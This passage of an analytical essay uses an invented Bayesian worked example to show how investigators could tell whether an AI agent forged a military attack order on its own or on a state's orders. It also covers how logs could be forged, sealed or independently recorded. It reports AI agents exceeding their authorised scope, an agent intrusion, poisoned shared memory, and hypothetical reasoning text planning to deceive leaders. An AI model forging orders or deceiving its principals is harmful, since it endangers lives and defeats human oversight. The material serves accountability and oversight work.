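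A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular notices about minor accidents could still make a later warning more credible. If A's officials had received ten accurate reports from C about stray agents, they would have some reason to take the eleventh seriously, though they would also have to consider that C might have built up that trust in order to abuse it.

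### Political reactions since the summer of 2026

The companies reacted to the exposures sooner than governments did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused again in September after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

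On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it may not have been a response to the intrusion.

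Other reactions went the opposite way. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

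These reactions show that governments and companies can accept that an AI agent did something nobody ordered. But the intrusion killed nobody, and nobody had much to gain by insisting that OpenAI had planned it. After a war had started, B would have casualties to answer for, and A would have to explain its bombing.

Acting on the finding could also do more harm to A than to OpenAI. OpenAI could pause a training run and lose some time to its competitors. If A's forces relied on the same model as C's agent, withdrawing the model during the fighting could leave them weaker while B's forces kept their own systems. A's generals would probably want to wait for a ceasefire, and B would have little reason to agree to one if it still believed that A had attacked on purpose.

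## A worked example: a forged intercept and four explanations

Governments that disagree about who forged the attack order may still agree on much of the evidence. An inquiry could use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to show them how far each finding should change their minds. The numbers below are invented to show the structure of the reasoning, since nobody has measured how often states order such forgeries or how often AI agents commit them unprompted.

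A has bombed B's airfields because of an order that B never sent, and C says that its AI acted alone. Before the investigators report their findings, A's analysts think a state order is 60 per cent likely, an error 20 per cent, interference by a third party (a hijacking or a backdoor) 15 per cent, and the agent's own initiative 5 per cent. The explanations must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so a mixed case, in which officers asked for some deception and the agent chose to forge an attack order, counts as a state order.

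The investigators then make four findings. The table shows how likely each one would be if a given explanation were true.

| Finding | Own initiative | State order | Third party | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace: the file came from a model in C's own system | 80% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Missing order: the logs show no order to deceive | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Stated aim: the reasoning text states an aim to deceive leaders | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
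| Audit: the model forges orders again, and auditors find no trigger | 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

None of these figures comes from data, but each has a reason. The trace is less likely if a state ordered the operation, because a careful government would run it from someone else's machines. Officers who wanted a forgery would usually leave some sign of it in the logs, but one time in ten they might give only a spoken order. They might also mislead the agent about its task, so its reasoning text might not state an aim to deceive. A model that made a mistake would almost never describe the mistake as a plan.

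*Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) describes the examiner's job as showing how well the evidence fits each possible cause of an event. Examiners do not determine the cause, because they see only the event's results.

### Bayes' rule, step by step

Out of a million investigations that fit the analysts' starting estimates, 50,000 would involve an agent acting on its own initiative, 600,000 an order from the state, 150,000 outside interference, and 200,000 an error.

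Investigators would trace the file to C's system in 40,000 of the own-initiative cases (80 per cent), 300,000 of the state-order cases, 90,000 of the third-party cases and 160,000 of the errors. Own initiative accounts for 6.8 per cent of these 590,000 cases, so after the trace the analysts should raise their estimate of it from 5 per cent to about 7.

Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

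P(explanation | finding) = P(explanation) × P(finding | explanation) ÷ P(finding)

P(finding) is the total chance of the finding across all the explanations, here 590,000 in a million. The analysts then use each result as the starting point for the next finding.

| After this finding | Own initiative | State order | Third party | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Trace | 7% | 51% | 15% | 27% |
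| Missing order | 14% | 12% | 18% | 56% |
| Stated aim | 50% | 8% | 38% | 4% |
| Audit | 81% | 2% | 15% | 1% |

The probability that the AI acted on its own initiative rises to about 81 per cent once all the evidence is considered. When the missing order is the only evidence, the best explanation is an honest error, because a model that makes a mistake has no order in its logs either. An inquiry that stopped there and announced that the AI had acted on its own would probably be wrong. The stated aim nearly rules out error, and the audit then helps distinguish own initiative from outside interference.

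### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists usually report the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines this as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With four explanations, "false" covers three of them, so comparing the explanations in pairs is clearer. The probability of finding no order is 90 per cent if the AI acted on its own initiative and 10 per cent if a state ordered it to act, which gives a ratio of 9.

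*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains how to use such a ratio. The decision-maker starts with odds, and multiplies them by the expert's likelihood ratio to get new odds:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

A's analysts start with a 60 per cent probability for a state order and 5 per cent for the AI's own initiative, or odds of 12 to 1 against own initiative compared with a state order. The likelihood ratios in favour of own initiative are 1.6 for the trace, 9 for the missing order, 5 for the stated aim and 6 for the audit. Their product is 432, which changes the odds to 36 to 1 in favour of own initiative.

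If the missing order were the only finding, the odds would still be 12 to 9 in favour of a state order. C's spokesman would therefore be wrong to say that, given the logs, it is nine times more likely that the agent acted alone than that anyone ordered the forgery. Treating the ratio as the odds is a common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, recommends that experts include a warning against it in their reports.

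The four findings are 300 times more likely if the AI acted on its own initiative than if it made an error, but only 16 times more likely than if a third party interfered, so outside interference still has a probability of 15 per cent at the end. Investigators could easily confuse outside interference with the AI's own initiative. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoned memory shared by several agents looked like a fault in the model itself. Suppose the investigators also searched the agent's memory and found nothing planted, and that this result was a third as likely under outside interference as under the other explanations. The probability of interference would fall to about 6 per cent, and that of own initiative would rise to 91 per cent.

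### If C could forge the evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the logs are genuine. If C held them and could rewrite them before anyone else saw them, a guilty C would remove its order and insert reasoning text in which the agent plans the deception by itself. Under a state order, the logs would then be 90 per cent likely to contain no order and 50 per cent likely to contain the stated aim, the same probabilities as under own initiative.

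| After this finding | Own initiative | State order | Third party | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Trace | 7% | 51% | 15% | 27% |
| Missing order, in logs C could forge | 7% | 55% | 9% | 29% |
| Stated aim, in logs C could forge | 11% | 80% | 8% | 1% |
| Audit by outsiders | 41% | 51% | 8% | 1% |
| The same audit, if C could stage it | 11% | 86% | 2% | Under 1% |

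The probability of own initiative falls from 81 to about 41 per cent, although the investigators' findings are the same. The two findings from the logs are now equally likely under own initiative and a state order (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they do not help distinguish between those explanations. They still count against an error, because C would have little reason to invent a plot if it had only made a mistake.

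The last row shows the result if C could also stage the audit, for instance by handing over a model that it had trained after the event to forge orders. A successful audit would then be 60 per cent likely under a state order as well, and the probability that the AI acted on its own initiative would fall to about 11 per cent. Of the four findings, only the trace would still favour own initiative over an order, and only weakly.

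A less extreme assumption is that a guilty C might have forged the logs. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it did, and outsiders run the audit, the probability that C acted on its own initiative is 74 per cent. If the chance of forgery is 50 per cent, that probability falls to 54 per cent. An inquiry therefore needs to estimate how easily C could have changed the logs before relying on them. Sealing the logs with an outside party before the crisis would make forgery less likely.

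### Why more logs would not help

C might respond to these doubts by releasing more logs, but they can strengthen its case only up to a limit. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a guilty C would replace its logs with perfect imitations of innocent ones. Innocent-looking logs are then at least a tenth as likely under a state order as under own initiative, so they can never favour own initiative by more than 10 to 1, however many C releases. Since the analysts started at 12 to 1 against own initiative, the logs alone could not persuade them.

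Courts have faced this problem with DNA evidence. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken argue that even a small chance of a false match can greatly reduce a match's value as evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 tests, a reported match is at most about 1,000 times more likely for a guilty suspect than for an innocent one, even if only one person in a billion shares the DNA profile.

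Additional evidence can weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police identity parades in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the parade so badly that each witness would pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from a 50 per cent chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability to 95 per cent. Even if the chance of such a failure is only 1 in 10,000, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses are often unsure, so a long run of perfect agreement suggests that the parade was badly run.

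Thousands of pages of logs from C without a single gap or contradiction should raise the same suspicion. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had gaps and lost entries, and C's genuine logs would probably have some too, so investigators might reasonably think such a clean set more likely to be forged than genuine.

One record from outside C's control could change the probabilities much more than any number of C's own files. In the worst case above, C could forge the logs and stage the audit, so the probability of own initiative was 11 per cent. Suppose a company in another country had kept a copy of every message sent to the agent, and the copy contained no order. If finding no order were 20 times less likely under a state order than under each of the other explanations, the probability of own initiative would rise to 63 per cent.

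Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, turn this principle into a rule. They propose a system for investigating groups of AI agents, and start from the assumption that "the record is produced by the suspects". What an inquiry may claim depends on the kind of evidence it has:

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| An account pieced together from ordinary logs | Ideas to investigate |
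| Sealed logs with proof that nothing is altered or missing, from one recorder | A description of what the logs recorded |
| The same, plus reruns that remove a suspected cause and show the effect | A claim about what caused the harm |
| The same, confirmed by independent recorders under separate control | A claim that names the person or organisation behind the agent |

By this standard C's own logs could not clear its officials, because C would be the only recorder. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no technique can defeat a dishonest recorder that controls the whole system. Investigators can only hope to catch it contradicting records kept elsewhere. The researchers also point out that nobody can add the missing safeguards afterwards. Nobody has tested the HANSARD design in an investigation, and its rules may be too strict for a government that has to decide within hours, but they are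 a sensible minimum for an official finding that names C or clears it.

### Findings that are not independent

The calculation's first fault is multiplying the findings as if each were a separate test. The missing order and the stated aim come from the same logs, so if C forged one, it almost certainly forged the other.

If the chance of forgery is 10 per cent, the two findings, taken separately, would have these probabilities under a state order: 18 per cent for the missing order, since C might have deleted it, and 14 per cent for the stated aim. An analyst who multiplied them would put the chance of both at 2.5 per cent. The correct figure is 5.4 per cent, because forgery would produce both together. Treating the findings as independent makes the evidence against a state order look about twice as strong as it is.

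The Forensic Science Regulator warns about the same error, calling it "double-counting". In this example, almost all the strength of the evidence comes from multiplying the ratios. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio between 3 and 10 means the findings are only "slightly more probable" under one account than the other, and a ratio below 3 does not help to choose between them. None of the four findings rates higher than "slightly more probable" when own initiative is compared with a state order, but the product of their ratios, 432, counts as "much more probable".

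Investigators can reduce the problem by judging overlapping findings together. They would ask how likely the whole set of logs would be if a state had given the order, allowing for the possibility that the logs were forged, and use one ratio for the set. Keeping the logs from the audit team would guard against bias but would not help if C had supplied both false logs and a false model.

### Disputed starting probabilities

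The other fault is that the answer depends on the probabilities the analysts start with. A's ministers might think it far-fetched that an AI would start a war by itself and give that explanation 1 per cent, while C's ministers might give it 20. The table shows the probability each would reach after the same four findings, with the other three explanations sharing the remainder in their original proportions.

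| Starting probability of own initiative | C could forge nothing | C could forge the logs | C could forge the logs and stage the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 81% | 41% | 11% |
| 20% | 95% | 77% | 38% |

If we start with a 1 per cent probability that the AI acted on its own initiative, the best evidence raises it only to 46 per cent. So A's ministers could accept every finding and still honestly doubt C's account.

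They would have less reason to keep accusing C's government. If C could not forge anything, the probability of a state order falls from 63 per cent to about 7 even for these sceptics, and the probability of outside interference rises to about 45. So A and C could disagree about whether the agent acted on its own and still agree that C's officials probably did not order the forgery. They would lose this agreement if C held the logs, because the sceptics would then put the probability of a state order at 76 per cent.

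Past cases cannot settle the starting value. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects AI agent incidents made public between February and September 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the collection cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. None of the incidents was an attempt to start a war, but states have staged provocations many times, which is a reason to give a state order a higher starting value.

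An inquiry can publish its likelihood ratios and let each government apply them to its own starting odds, so the inquiry does not have to choose odds itself. If A rejected the conclusion, it would then have to say whether it disputed a particular finding or had begun with a very low estimate.

### Stating the answer in words

Few ministers would read the tables, so the inquiry would also have to state its result in words, which officials can easily misunderstand. In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the colleagues who agreed on this phrase had meant anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance.

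American intelligence agencies now attach probability ranges to such words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent, "unlikely" as 20 to 45 and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20. On this scale, it is very likely that the agent acted on its own initiative if C could forge nothing, unlikely if C could forge the logs, and very unlikely if C could stage the audit as well.

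ODNI also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. They must consider whether a source might be deceiving them.

Because C held the logs, they are open to doubt, and that doubt should reduce the 81 per cent itself, as it does in the calculation. Reporting that the agent very likely acted alone, but with low confidence, would be unsatisfactory. NIU (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University, gives the example of analysts who say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgement. The paper calls the combination nonsensical. Analysts who seriously doubt their sources should not be almost certain.

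NIU also found, based on information up to April 2019, that American agencies disagreed about what confidence levels measured. Forensic experts also use the same words to mean different things. The Regulator uses "much more probable" for likelihood ratios in the hundreds. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces another scale that uses the phrase for ratios in the thousands. Its review of 17 papers could not establish which format people understand best. If A and B each appointed experts, the experts should agree on one scale before they started.

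Numbers can also mislead by looking more exact than they are. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should calculate ratios from data and reject personal estimates altogether. The Regulator allows personal estimates if the expert discloses them, but an expert who has only experience to rely on must report the result in words. Auditors could get some data by testing models with known planted goals, but nobody is likely to have a representative sample of secret orders to forge evidence.

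Expert estimates can be far off. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. In the original calculation, the missing order, the stated aim and the audit are each 10 per cent likely under a state order. If all three figures should have been 30 per cent, the probability of own initiative would be 51 per cent instead of 81.

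The argument might also be wrong even if each figure in it looks reasonable. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If A's analysts gave this calculation an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and would otherwise go back to 5 per cent, their overall estimate would be 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 5, or about 66 per cent.

Knowing which system acted is usually easier than knowing why. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence in each separately in a table of 16 entries, some of which cover several incidents. They had high confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible in 13 entries, but high confidence in the explanation in only one, a controlled experiment on pricing. They rated the explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion "medium" and noted that it was contested, even though investigators had read the agents' reasoning.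 Even complete logs may not show why a system acted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent, though newer models may do better.

An inquiry could therefore be more confident in tracing the forged order to C's system than in explaining why it was forged. For the explanation, it would do best to publish two estimates, depending on whether C could have altered the logs. If it could not, the agent very likely acted on its own initiative, but if it could, there is a roughly even chance that C's government ordered the forgery. ODNI asks analysts to say what new evidence would change a judgement, and here that would be a copy of the logs from a machine that C did not control.
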